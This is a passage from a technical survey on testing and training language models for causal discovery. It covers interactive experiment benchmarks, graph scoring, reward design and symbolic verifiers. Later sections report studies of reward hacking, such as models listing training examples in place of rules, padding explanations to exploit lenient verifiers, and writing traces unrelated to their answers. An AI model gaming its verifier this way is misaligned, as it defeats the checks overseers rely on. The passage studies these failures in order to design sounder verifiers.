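In the tasks described so far, the prompt contains all the evidence. Researchers could not determine the direction of the arrow between exercise and the supplement from observational data, but they could with an experiment. If they gave the supplement to randomly chosen people and those people began to exercise more, the arrow would run from the supplement to exercise.

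In interactive causal discovery, the language model chooses the experiments. It receives some initial data, sets a variable and uses the result to choose the next experiment. When it stops or runs out of budget, it submits a causal graph, a prediction or both. *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (2025) was an early benchmark of this kind. Researchers have used the four main environments in this section only to evaluate models. The little evidence about training comes from other systems.

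### One episode of CausaLab

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the model in a simulated laboratory with crystals. A crystal's properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another and its resonance frequency. For each episode, a program generates a new causal graph of three to seven variables and new equations, so the model cannot rely on remembered facts. Most episodes use linear equations without noise.

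Suppose the hidden equations are:

conductivity = base value + 0.5 × temperature

frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + 3 × conductivity

The base value differs from crystal to crystal. The model starts with records of two crystals and can experiment on a third. It must predict the frequency of a fourth, the reactor crystal, whose other properties it can see.

| Crystal | Temperature | Conductivity | Frequency |
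|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 10 | 30 | 130 |
| Second record | 20 | 40 | 180 |
| Experimental crystal | 20 | 25 | 135 |
| The same, after raising temperature by 10 | 30 | 30 | 170 |
| The same, after raising only conductivity by 20 | 20 | 45 | 195 |
| Reactor crystal | 40 | 50 | ? |

Raising the temperature also raises conductivity, but raising conductivity does not change the temperature, so the arrow must run from temperature to conductivity. These experiments change a property's base value but keep the influence of its causes, whereas the do-operator would remove that influence.

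In the standard setting, the model gets two records and 4 × (k − 1) experiments for a graph with k variables, so it would have eight here. At every step it also writes down its current hypothesis about the arrows, the equation for frequency and the coefficients. A program scores this hypothesis separately from the prediction.

### Scoring a graph

Two common scores compare the submitted arrows with the true ones. Directed F1 is the usual F1 applied to arrows, so precision is the share of submitted arrows that are right and recall is the share of true arrows found. A reversed arrow counts as wrong. Structural Hamming distance is the number of pairs of variables on which the two graphs disagree, so each missing, extra or reversed arrow adds one.

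The true graph in the crystal example has three arrows: temperature → conductivity, temperature → frequency and conductivity → frequency.

| Submitted graph | Precision | Recall | Directed F1 | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three arrows correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrow between temperature and conductivity missing | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Arrow between temperature and conductivity reversed | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
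| All three arrows reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A model can have a fairly high average F1 without getting most graphs entirely right. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a system built on GPT-4o-mini averaged an F1 of 72.5% on a test with simulated gene networks but recovered only 31.1% of the graphs exactly.

### Right predictions without the whole graph

A model can predict the reactor crystal's frequency without running any experiments. The second record and the experimental crystal have the same temperature, but their conductivities differ by 15 and their frequencies by 45, so each unit of conductivity adds 3 to the frequency. Comparing the two records then shows that each degree adds 2, which leaves a base of 20. The reactor crystal's frequency must be 20 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 50 = 250.

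This calculation never uses the arrow between temperature and conductivity. It works because all the reactor crystal's other properties are visible and, in the standard episodes, frequency does not affect them. With k variables, the linear equation for frequency has at most k unknowns, so k sufficiently different readings are enough to solve it. The prompt includes an instruction to reason about causes rather than fit curves to the data, but the prediction score is the same either way.

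OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, got these results on graphs with six variables:

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Directed F1, whole graph | Directed F1, arrows into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 92% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 5 observations and up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Up to 20 experiments | 82% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

When the model had only observations, every arrow it submitted was right, but on average it found only 32% of the true arrows. Yang and colleagues do not report how often a correct prediction came with a flawed graph, but the averages imply that this happened in at least 60% of runs, since at most 32% of the graphs can have been complete.

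The graphs were incomplete, but the model had not misidentified the causes of frequency. Without experiments, it also had little basis for choosing the direction of some of the missing arrows, so it may have been right to leave them out. The gap shows that the prediction task does not require the full graph, but it is weaker evidence that the model misunderstood the mechanism.

Combining observations with experiments gave much better causal graphs but worse predictions. GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 90% of the time with five observations and 72% to 80% of the time when it could also experiment. The smaller GPT-5-mini also recovered better graphs with both kinds of evidence.

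Yang and colleagues describe experiments without observations as weak for both prediction and graph recovery. That fits GPT-5-mini's results, but GPT-5.2 predicted 98% to 100% of frequencies correctly on four-variable graphs, even though its F1 for the arrows into frequency was 0.24 to 0.33. Predicting so many exact numbers with the wrong equation would be hard, so the model more likely worked out the equation but didn't enter it in the required hypothesis. If so, the low graph scores partly measure whether the model recorded what it had worked out.

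Other tests show that a model's success at finding the equation can change without a similar change in its success at finding the graph. When the equations became quadratic, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable graphs fell from 48% to 24%, while its F1 for the whole graph fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. When the researchers gave it the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it run its own, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 fell to 0.73. The extra readings helped it solve for the coefficients but not identify the graph's arrows.

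### Stopping before the hypothesis fits the data

GPT-5-mini usually stopped with about half its experiments unused. Successful runs did this as often as failed ones, so unused experiments alone don't indicate a mistake. But failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted measurements the model had already made.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a step in which the model checks its hypothesis against all its data before answering. Accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 60%, but this is only six more correct answers in 50 episodes, with one run each, so chance could explain much of the gain. The check is still sensible, because a correct equation must reproduce every reading when there is no noise.

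A check like this would catch wrong coefficients more reliably than a missing arrow. In the crystal example, the frequency equation fits all five complete readings whether or not the hypothesis includes the arrow from temperature to conductivity. To detect the missing arrow, the model would also have to check whether its graph explains why raising the temperature increased conductivity.

### When experiments do not improve the graph

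*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) uses noisy data and requires the model to find only the graph. Each of the 48 test graphs has four to seven variables. The model receives 15 to 50 observations, and each experiment fixes one variable and returns 10 to 25 new samples. The budget is the smallest number of experiments that could determine every arrow, plus at most two more.

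Their strongest method was the PC algorithm followed by a simple rule for experiments. The rule picks the variable with the most undirected lines and sets it well above its average. If a neighbor's average then changes enough, the rule draws the arrow towards that neighbor, and otherwise it draws the arrow the other way.

| Method | Directed F1 without experiments | Directed F1 with experiments | Structural Hamming distance with experiments |
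|---|---|---|---|
| PC and the simple rule | 13.6% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| Random graph | 23.6% | 23.6% | 8.18 |

Experiments tripled the classical method's score, but the language models did not benefit from them. The models had to read the samples as raw numbers, which may have made small shifts hard to see, but giving them tools for correlations and independence tests did not help. With the tools, Sonnet's score with experiments fell to 28.0%, and both models ran fewer experiments. More recent models might do better.

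The random graphs score well because the true graphs have many arrows. At the easiest level, five of the six possible pairs are connected, so a randomly drawn arrow is right 42% of the time. With sparser graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%. Any reward based on F1 would need a similar baseline, since a model could otherwise get substantial reward by drawing arrows at random.

### Where the experiments go wrong

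*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate the failures more precisely. The model has to find the direct causes of one outcome in a noisy simulated population and estimate the size of each effect. It chooses which variables to set and how many people to sample, and experiments cost more than observations.

The main difficulty is telling direct causes from indirect ones. In the crystal example, raising the temperature by 10 raises the frequency by 35, of which 20 is direct and 15 comes through conductivity. If the direct effect were zero, the frequency would still rise by 15, and a careless experimenter would wrongly list temperature as a direct cause. A controlled experiment avoids this mistake by changing one variable while holding the others fixed.

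Across 3,802 episodes with 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of mistakes to the choice of experiments. A program classifies each mistake by checking which experiments the model ran on the variable it wrongly included or left out. The program attributes the mistake to the choice of experiments if the model never tested the variable, tested it without holding the others fixed, or used too few samples. It attributes the mistake to interpretation only if the model had already collected adequate evidence.

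This rule tends to favor the paper's conclusion. If a model never collects good evidence, the rule counts its failure as one of poor experiments, even if the model would have misread good evidence. The program also doesn't count what a model learns from observations. These worlds have no hidden variables, so a regression that adjusts for the right variables can identify a direct cause, but the program would still record that cause as never tested.

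A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives better evidence. When the researchers supplied results from controlled experiments, the model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds, compared with 9 when the experiments left the other variables free. The model could interpret suitable evidence, but it did not reliably notice when the evidence measured total effects instead of direct ones. This failure is partly one of interpretation, although the model could also have avoided it by running more experiments.

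Raising the model's budget 125-fold increased exact recovery from 17% to 78%, but the model still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes. In a separate comparison, limiting how many samples the model could buy at once raised the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and exact recovery from 21% to 64%.

A written five-step procedure also got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. With it, they found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of worlds. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without the procedure. Two other models ran controlled experiments without being told to but scored only 60% and 53%, so running such experiments does not guarantee finding the right causes.

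### Acting on the evidence

A model might find a useful intervention without understanding why it works. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking models to repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data center. The system has about 25 controls, and the model can run 15 experiments before it recommends settings and gives a causal account of the fault. A program tests the settings on the hidden system and accepts them if they achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

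Once the models had tested a working fix in an experiment, they recommended one 95% of the time. But only 55% of the working fixes they recommended came with a correct causal account. In the other cases, the models named the wrong signal as a sign of the hidden cause, missed some misleading correlations, or got the direction of a control's effect wrong.

| Model | Working fix | Working fix and correct account |
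|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 17% |

(The first row averages three runs on 54 worlds, while the second gives one run.)

In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in 89% of the worlds but found a working fix in only half. It often failed to find the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested them, repaired about 51% of the worlds. Passing the repair test therefore requires some experimentation but little causal explanation. *CausalGame* (2026) reports a similar gap between task success and causal reasoning. Its best model had a 68% survival rate, but only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned credit for causal reasoning.

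### Training a model to choose experiments

No published study appears to have used RLVR to train a language model to recover a causal graph by running experiments. Deb and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for experimental design as a possible extension of their benchmark. The closest result on choosing interventions is in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, where Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

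ACE already knows the causal graph. Its task is to choose experiments that help a separate learner, made of small neural networks, estimate how each variable depends on its causes. Training repeats these steps:

1. The language model receives the graph, the learner's current errors and the recent experiments, then proposes four interventions.
2. The program tries each intervention on the true system and uses the results to train a copy of the learner.
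3. It ranks the interventions mainly by how much they reduce the learner's error, with small bonuses for variables the learner predicts badly and for variety.
4. It applies the best one to the real learner and trains the language model to prefer the best to the worst.

On a five-variable system, the learner's median error fell to 0.61 with ACE, compared with 1.99 with a method that calculates the expected information from each experiment and 2.06 with PPO. ACE tries four experiments for each one it counts, so the comparison understates how much data it uses. The extra trials alone do not explain the result, because randomly proposed interventions ranked the same way left an error of 2.10.

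The result for 30 variables is less stable. ACE's best error during training averaged 1.95, against about 5.8 for simple methods such as choosing at random. By the end of training, its error averaged 4.13, with a standard deviation of 3.61 across three runs. ACE's performance fluctuates, so its best score overstates how well it works. ACE also adapts the language model to one system at a time, so these tests do not show that the model learned how to investigate an unfamiliar system.

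Cooper and Velasquez think PPO failed because experiments become less informative as the learner improves. The average gain fell about 500-fold, so PPO's second network had to keep revising its estimate of a normal reward. DPO uses only the ranking of experiments, which doesn't depend on the size of the gains. GRPO might work for a similar reason, since its advantages stay the same when every reward in a group shrinks by the same factor. Late in training, however, GRPO would also magnify noise in very small differences between experiments.

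*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) comes closer to RLVR with experiments. It trains a 9-billion-parameter model by online reinforcement learning in simulated laboratories. In one type of task, the model analyses data behind a claimed treatment effect, designs and runs a replication within a budget, then decides whether the claim holds. A verifier checks its decisions against the hidden truth. The model uses causal evidence and chooses an experiment, but it does not have to discover a graph.

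### What each reward would pay for

A reward for correct predictions would encourage a model in CausaLab to fit the frequency equation and ignore the other arrows. *SR-Scientist* (2025) uses such a reward, which rises as prediction error falls, to train models to discover scientific equations. This suits a task where the equation is the goal, but it does not test whether a model has found the causal structure that predictions don't depend on.

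The remedy is to ask for predictions that do depend on it. In the crystal example, the model could have to predict the reactor's frequency after its temperature rises by 10. The correct answer is 285, because conductivity would rise too. A model that missed the arrow from temperature to conductivity would answer 270. *ReplaySCM* (2026), another benchmark used for evaluation, applies this idea more broadly. Its program runs the model's submitted rules under interventions the model has not seen and checks the results.

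A reward for the graph itself would give credit for every arrow, including those irrelevant to the prediction. *CauSight* (2025) used GRPO with a reward based on the precision and recall of causal graphs, but its models infer the graphs from images and run no experiments.

Both graph scores can reward guessing. Suppose a model knows the two arrows into frequency and that temperature and conductivity are connected, but not in which direction. Leaving that arrow out gives an F1 of 0.80. Guessing its direction at random gives an F1 of 1 half the time and 0.67 otherwise, for an average of 0.83. Guessing also halves the expected structural Hamming distance, from 1 to 0.5. Running the experiment would give the full score, but a model that often misread its experiments might do better by guessing. Adding one point for a correct arrow and subtracting one for a wrong arrow would remove the average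 gain from this guess.

A final reward also gives little information about which of a dozen experiments was useful. Rewarding the information gained from each experiment would help with this. If two directions for an arrow are equally likely, an experiment that settles the question gains one bit, and repeating it gains nothing. Roy and Parbhoo's system uses a similar calculation to choose its questions, although its language model only simulates the results. Calculating this gain requires keeping a probability for every plausible graph, which Cooper and Velasquez say becomes impractical beyond roughly twenty variables.

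Information rewards would reward a model for running a good experiment even if it then misread the result, so they need to be combined with a reward for the final answer. They can also lead to narrow behavior. When Cooper and Velasquez removed ACE's small bonus for variety, the model kept intervening on a single variable and the error rose to 2.82, higher than with random choices.

Rewarding efficiency is riskier still. Deb and colleagues measure efficiency as the smallest sufficient number of experiments divided by the number the model used, capped at 100%, so a model that runs no experiments gets 100%. Both language models reached that score when they had statistical tools, mostly by experimenting less. A training reward could avoid this by counting efficiency only when the submitted graph is correct.

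## What the verifier checks: answers, rules and derivations

Most of the training described so far rewards only the final answer. Suppose a shortcut fails on a share q of the tasks, while careful reasoning gets the right answer with probability a. The shortcut then earns an average reward of 1 − q and careful reasoning earns a, so a reward for answers favors the shortcut whenever

1 − q > a

If the shortcut fails on one task in ten and careful reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, the shortcut earns 0.9 and careful reasoning earns 0.6. Either number can change which one wins:

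| Shortcut fails on (q) | Careful reasoning succeeds on (a) | Shortcut earns | Careful reasoning earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Designers can raise q by generating more tasks that defeat the shortcut, and raise a by starting with easier tasks or with SFT. But tasks that defeat the shortcut often take more arithmetic, so raising q this way may lower a.

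The same inequality holds for GRPO. For example, a group of eight might contain one attempt that uses careful reasoning and seven that use the shortcut. With q = 0.1 and a = 0.6, the careful attempt is the only right one in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of such groups, where its advantage is +2.65. It is the only wrong one in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, where its advantage is −2.65. In the remaining groups, every advantage is zero. Training therefore discourages careful reasoning six times as often as it encourages it. Something close to this probably happened to the 3B models that stopped calculating on RLCausal.

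A verifier that also examines how the model reached its answer can reduce the shortcut's reward directly. If it accepts a share f of the correct answers produced by the shortcut, the shortcut earns (1 − q) × f. In the first row of the table, careful reasoning would earn more than the shortcut if f fell below two-thirds. The check can be imperfect, as long as the model can't learn to get past it.

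### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the shortcut never fails. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that explains the difference. If train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east. But a model can also just list the eastbound trains, which here means stating that train0 goes east. A verifier accepts both answers if it only checks that the submission labels every given train correctly. With q = 0, the list earns full reward, so finding the rule can't earn more.

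To tell the two apart, the researchers rename the trains and cars, keep their colors and other attributes, and run the same submission again. The model answers only once and never reads the renamed version. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it uses names that no longer exist. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, and these answers also fail after renaming.

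These are the numbers of submissions, out of 1,000 tasks, that passed the original check and failed after renaming:

| Model | Passed only under the original names |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 |

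Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models trained without RLVR showed it, but neither did the two OLMo-3 models, which were trained with RLVR. The researchers can only presume how OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models. The comparison within the OLMo family is more informative, since OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but more of it.

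More than 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the tasks. On the hardest quarter, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule only 3% of the time and submitted a list for 184 of 250 tasks. This fits the inequality, since a model that rarely succeeds at careful reasoning gains little from attempting it.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with RLVR for about 500 steps, one with a verifier that used the original names and one with a verifier that used new names. In the run with the original names, the rewards under original and new names agreed until about step 250. After that, the reward under the original names kept rising while the reward under new names stalled, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with new names, the gap stayed near zero. The size of the gap is uncertain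 because there was only one run of each kind, but the verifier was the only intended difference between them.

These tasks are not causal, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to causal reasoning. The answer to most causal tasks is yes, no or a number, so there are no examples to list. Renaming also detects only shortcuts that depend on names. A model that always subtracts two rates, for example, gives the same answer whatever the variables are called.

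A verifier can still use the method behind the test by running a submitted rule on a second case that preserves what the rule should depend on and changes what it should not depend on. But the model must then submit something a program can run, such as a rule, an equation or a formula, because a numerical answer such as 0.45 cannot be tried on another graph.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

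A reasoning trace may not provide the missing evidence, because models can write one without using it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that includes geometry, Sudoku and matrix manipulation. The main experiments compare Qwen2.5-3B's traces before and after RLVR.

One measure is how much the trace influences the answer. The researchers cut the trace short after each token and make the model answer at that point. They compare the probability it gives to its eventual answer with the probability it gives after the full trace, and average the difference over all the cuts. A score of zero means that the model gave the answer the same probability before writing any of the trace as it did after the full trace. The paper calls this measure "causal importance", meaning the trace's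 effect on the answer, not skill at causal questions.

The other measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o mini solves the problem twice, once with the question and the trace and once with only the trace. The trace counts as sufficient if the two answers agree.

After RLVR, influence had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In many other cases, the model seems to have learned to answer without reasoning. The researchers also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored about five points higher on average than the models that wrote traces. Where either measure was high, the models that wrote traces scored 18 points higher.

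Adding either measure to the reward fixed the problem. The new reward for each attempt was the usual answer score plus the influence or sufficiency score, weighted equally. Training on one measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could make its trace look sufficient by copying the question into it, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question from the traces before scoring them.

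SFT before RLVR also helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, SFT on just 64 worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini raised influence to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Unlike the added rewards, it also raised accuracy.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. In the supplement example, a trace could contain a simple subtraction: 60% of takers are healthy and 40% of non-takers are, so the supplement raises the chance of good health by 20 points. This ignores the confounder, but the trace could still score well on both measures, because the answer depends on the trace and any reader could recover the answer from it. A low influence score is also not always a sign of a fault. A model that solves the problem in the first few lines and spends the rest of the trace checking would get a low score, because most of the cuts come after it has the answer.

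Rewarding these measures would therefore make a causal shortcut easier to see without reducing the reward it receives. This would still help, because a verifier can reject a bad method only if the model writes it down and uses it.

### Deriving one causal formula from another

The right formula for a causal question can take many forms. He, Huang and colleagues deal with this in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*. Their program, DoVerifier, tries to turn the model's formula into the reference formula using the ordinary rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules:

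1. Add or drop an observation if it provides no further information about the outcome.
2. Replace setting a variable with observing it, or the reverse, if no open backdoor path connects the variable to the outcome.
3. Add or drop an intervention if it has no effect on the outcome.

A program can test each condition on a copy of the graph. The program first deletes the arrows into the variables that the formula already sets. For rule 2, it also deletes the arrows out of the variable in question. For rule 3, it instead deletes the arrows into that variable, unless the variable is a direct or indirect cause of something the formula observes. The rule applies if the variable and the outcome are then independent given the other variables in the formula.

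These rules are enough to derive backdoor adjustment for the supplement example, where exercise (Z) affects both the supplement (X) and health (Y). Ordinary probability gives

P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | do(X), Z=z) × P(Z=z | do(X))

The supplement does not affect exercise, so rule 3 turns the last term into P(Z=z). Once exercise is held fixed, no backdoor path is open, so rule 2 turns do(X) into X in the other term:

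P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

If the arrow between exercise and the supplement is reversed, the step that used rule 3 is no longer allowed, because taking the supplement now changes how much people exercise. Rule 2 then gives P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X) directly. So the same formula can be right for one graph and wrong for another, and comparing text cannot detect this.

DoVerifier searches for such derivations automatically. It applies every permitted rewrite to the model's formula, then does the same to each result until it reaches the reference formula or a step limit. A successful search proves that the two formulas are equivalent. The paper's formal language covers only single probabilities such as P(Y | do(X), Z), so it would need to be extended to handle a sum like the one above.

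He and colleagues had four small models write formulas for CLadder questions and judged them in three ways. These are the shares that each method accepted:

| Model | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Text matching rejected more than a third of the formulas from Mistral that DoVerifier accepted. As a training reward, it would have penalized the model for correct formulas. GPT-4o was not a safe substitute, because it must have rejected at least 22% of the Llama Instruct model's formulas even though they matched the reference exactly.

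But in most of the equivalences DoVerifier found, the model had written a formula with do(X) and the reference used only observed quantities. The model had named the right quantity, but the program supplied the step that justified calculating it from observations. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid marking a correct formula wrong. In training, though, a model could earn the reward by translating the question into symbols, since P(Y | do(X)) is always equivalent to a correct formula for it. A training verifier would have to require a formula without the do-operator, along with the steps that remove it.

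The graph raises a similar problem. DoVerifier can use a graph that the language model wrote, and if the model leaves out the confounder, simple subtraction becomes valid under that graph. For generated tasks, the verifier can easily avoid this by using the generator's own graph.

### Symbolic checks as a training reward

No published study appears to have used DoVerifier as a training reward. He and colleagues used it to evaluate models and to give them feedback, where the program flagged a possible fault and the model tried once more. The share of accepted formulas rose for all four models, with the largest rise from 73% to 93%, though they note that asking again might by itself account for some of the gain.

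*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a training result. Its program, CALVER, reads a trace with six labelled parts: the graph, the question, the proposed method, the operation used, the calculated result and the answer. For an effect estimate, it checks that the proposed variables block every backdoor path, recalculates the result and checks that the answer follows from it. It never uses a reference answer, which matters because a question can have several right ones. For example, if U is a confounder and P affects only the outcome, a model can adjust for U alone or for both U and P.

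The paper mainly uses CALVER to choose among eight sampled answers, without training. On CLEAR questions that ask for any one valid answer, CALVER picked a valid one 42.1% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the best of the general-purpose methods, which included a learned reward model and a language-model judge. Vaidya and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained by GRPO with a reward derived from the verifier. Its first answer was valid 27.5% of the time, compared with 23.6% for both the untrained model and a version trained with SFT. The difference is small and the study was not designed to measure it, so the result shows little more than that such training is feasible.

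*VeriLogic* (2026) takes the idea further in logic by rewarding a model for formal proofs that a program has checked, as well as for the final answer. Its checks cover the proofs and the stated verdicts but not each sentence of the reasoning around them. A causal verifier could likewise establish that a derivation is valid, but not that the accompanying prose describes how the model found it.

### Verifiers that accept wrong work

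Checking the derivation helps only if the check reliably catches errors, and CALVER's standard score missed some. Of 585 traces with the highest possible score, 51 had the wrong final answer. In 45 of these, the effect was so close to the threshold in the question that a permitted rounding error could change the answer. In the other six, the model had included the treatment among the variables to adjust for.

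Those six matter despite their small number. When the treatment is in the adjustment set, the program can overwrite the treated and untreated cases with the same value and so calculate an effect of zero. If a training reward had this gap, a model could adjust for the treatment every time, report zero and pass the numerical check without reasoning about the graph. Vaidya and colleagues describe the problem and define a stricter check that excludes such sets and borderline cases, and no wrong trace passed it.

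Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models differ in how much random error they tolerate, but they can't learn to exploit it. The suspected error in CauGym's answer key would be more dangerous than random error because it seems to follow a simple rule, which a model could learn.

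*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment outside causal inference in which the reward depends on the reasons for an answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and the model must name the ones that settled the decision. A program can work these out exactly, so the researchers could train with a flawed verifier and still measure the true quality of every explanation. Quality started at 0.731 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

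| Verifier used for training | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| Exact check of the named features | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Language-model judge | 0.87 |
| Decision only | 0.71 |
| Named features are enough to settle the decision, extras allowed | 0.67 and 0.64 (two runs) |

When the verifier allowed explanations to include extra features, the model learned to name almost every feature. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when three had determined the decision. The verifier's scores came close to perfect while the explanations got worse. When only the decision was rewarded, nearly every attempt was right from the start, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

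When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the verifier that allowed extras reduced quality by 0.02 to 0.10 relative to exact checking, much less than the reduction of about 0.22 in the original runs. The reduction still appeared in all ten repetitions and was statistically clear in seven.

A causal verifier could have the same flaw. If it only checked whether the trace named the confounder, a model could pass by listing every variable in the graph. The verifier has to test the whole adjustment set against the graph. A simple penalty for extra variables would be the wrong fix, because adjusting for some of them is harmless, while adjusting for others, such as a mediator, gives the wrong effect.

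### Finding the errors, and the cost of checking steps

The training record cannot reveal this kind of failure, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves. If the verifier accepts the same responses in a world where all of them are correct and in a world where some are wrong, training produces the same rewards and updates in both, so nothing in the record can distinguish the two worlds. Detecting the failure requires information about correctness from another source.

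In one experiment, a small model replaces digits in a sequence and a verifier checks only the last two. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, wrong and exploitative responses, and each prompt included a misleading hint. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the training updates, 95.2% were correct. The experiment shows how bad undetected errors can become, but its set-up made cheating unusually easy, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

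Researchers can also test a verifier before training. Arunkumar and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The reward for the decision alone did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The verifier that allowed extras did so 20.8% of the time and tended to score explanations too high. These results predicted how training would fail, but not how badly. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find errors in mathematics verifiers without human judges. A verifier should still accept a correct answer after a change that preserves its meaning, and reject it after a change that alters its meaning. Reordering the observed variables in a causal formula preserves its meaning, but replacing do(X) with X often does not.

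Such checks need little computing power on small graphs. CALVER takes 1 to 8 milliseconds per trace on an ordinary processor, and checking eight traces adds about 7% to the computation needed to generate them. DoVerifier also takes milliseconds on CLadder's questions, but its search can grow exponentially with the length of the derivation. If ten rewrites were possible at every step, five steps could produce up to 100,000 sequences. A verifier that receives the model's own steps could avoid most of this search by checking them one at a time.

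Checks that use a language model take more computation than rule-based checks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, sending answers to a model after a rule-based check improved scores by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. The sufficiency reward requires two answers from GPT-4o mini for every attempt. A larger judge does not necessarily help. On the CLEAR questions, a 72-billion-parameter judge that received the graph did about as well as choosing the most common answer, although newer models might do better.

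The larger drawback of symbolic checking is that the model must write its reasoning in a form the program can read. CALVER improved selection by 5 points for a model with no practice in its six-part format and by 10 to 18 points for models that had learned it. A training reward that rejected every badly formatted trace would at first mostly train the model to follow the format, and it could also reject sound reasoning that didn't fit. As a compromise, a program for generated causal tasks could fairly easily score all the answers and check the full derivation for only a random sample of those it accepts.

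## Tests that separate causal structure from wording and recalled facts

A model asked whether smoking causes lung cancer may recall that it does, and a verifier would reward that answer the same as one reached by causal reasoning. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating causal facts from their training text.

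### The causal parrots argument

A scientist could infer from measurements in many places that air gets colder with altitude, while a language model can read this in an encyclopedia. A model that learns from text also picks up false statements, which would explain why it is right about some causes and wrong about others.

Zečević and colleagues start from the theorem that observations alone generally cannot settle causal questions. A model that has only observed text can still answer such questions correctly, because text reports what people have concluded about causes and the model can learn which statements tend to go with which questions. The researchers call these patterns "correlations of causal facts". Proving their conjecture that models rely on these patterns would require tracing the facts in the training data, which they consider close to impossible.

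Some of Zečević and colleagues' own results are hard to explain as recall. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about causal chains of invented things, such as whether a "quab" causes a "wahrg" if the quab causes something else that causes the wahrg. No training text could have supplied that fact. Zečević and colleagues note that a model may just copy the steps in the worked examples, but add that children sometimes solve mathematics problems in the same mechanical way.

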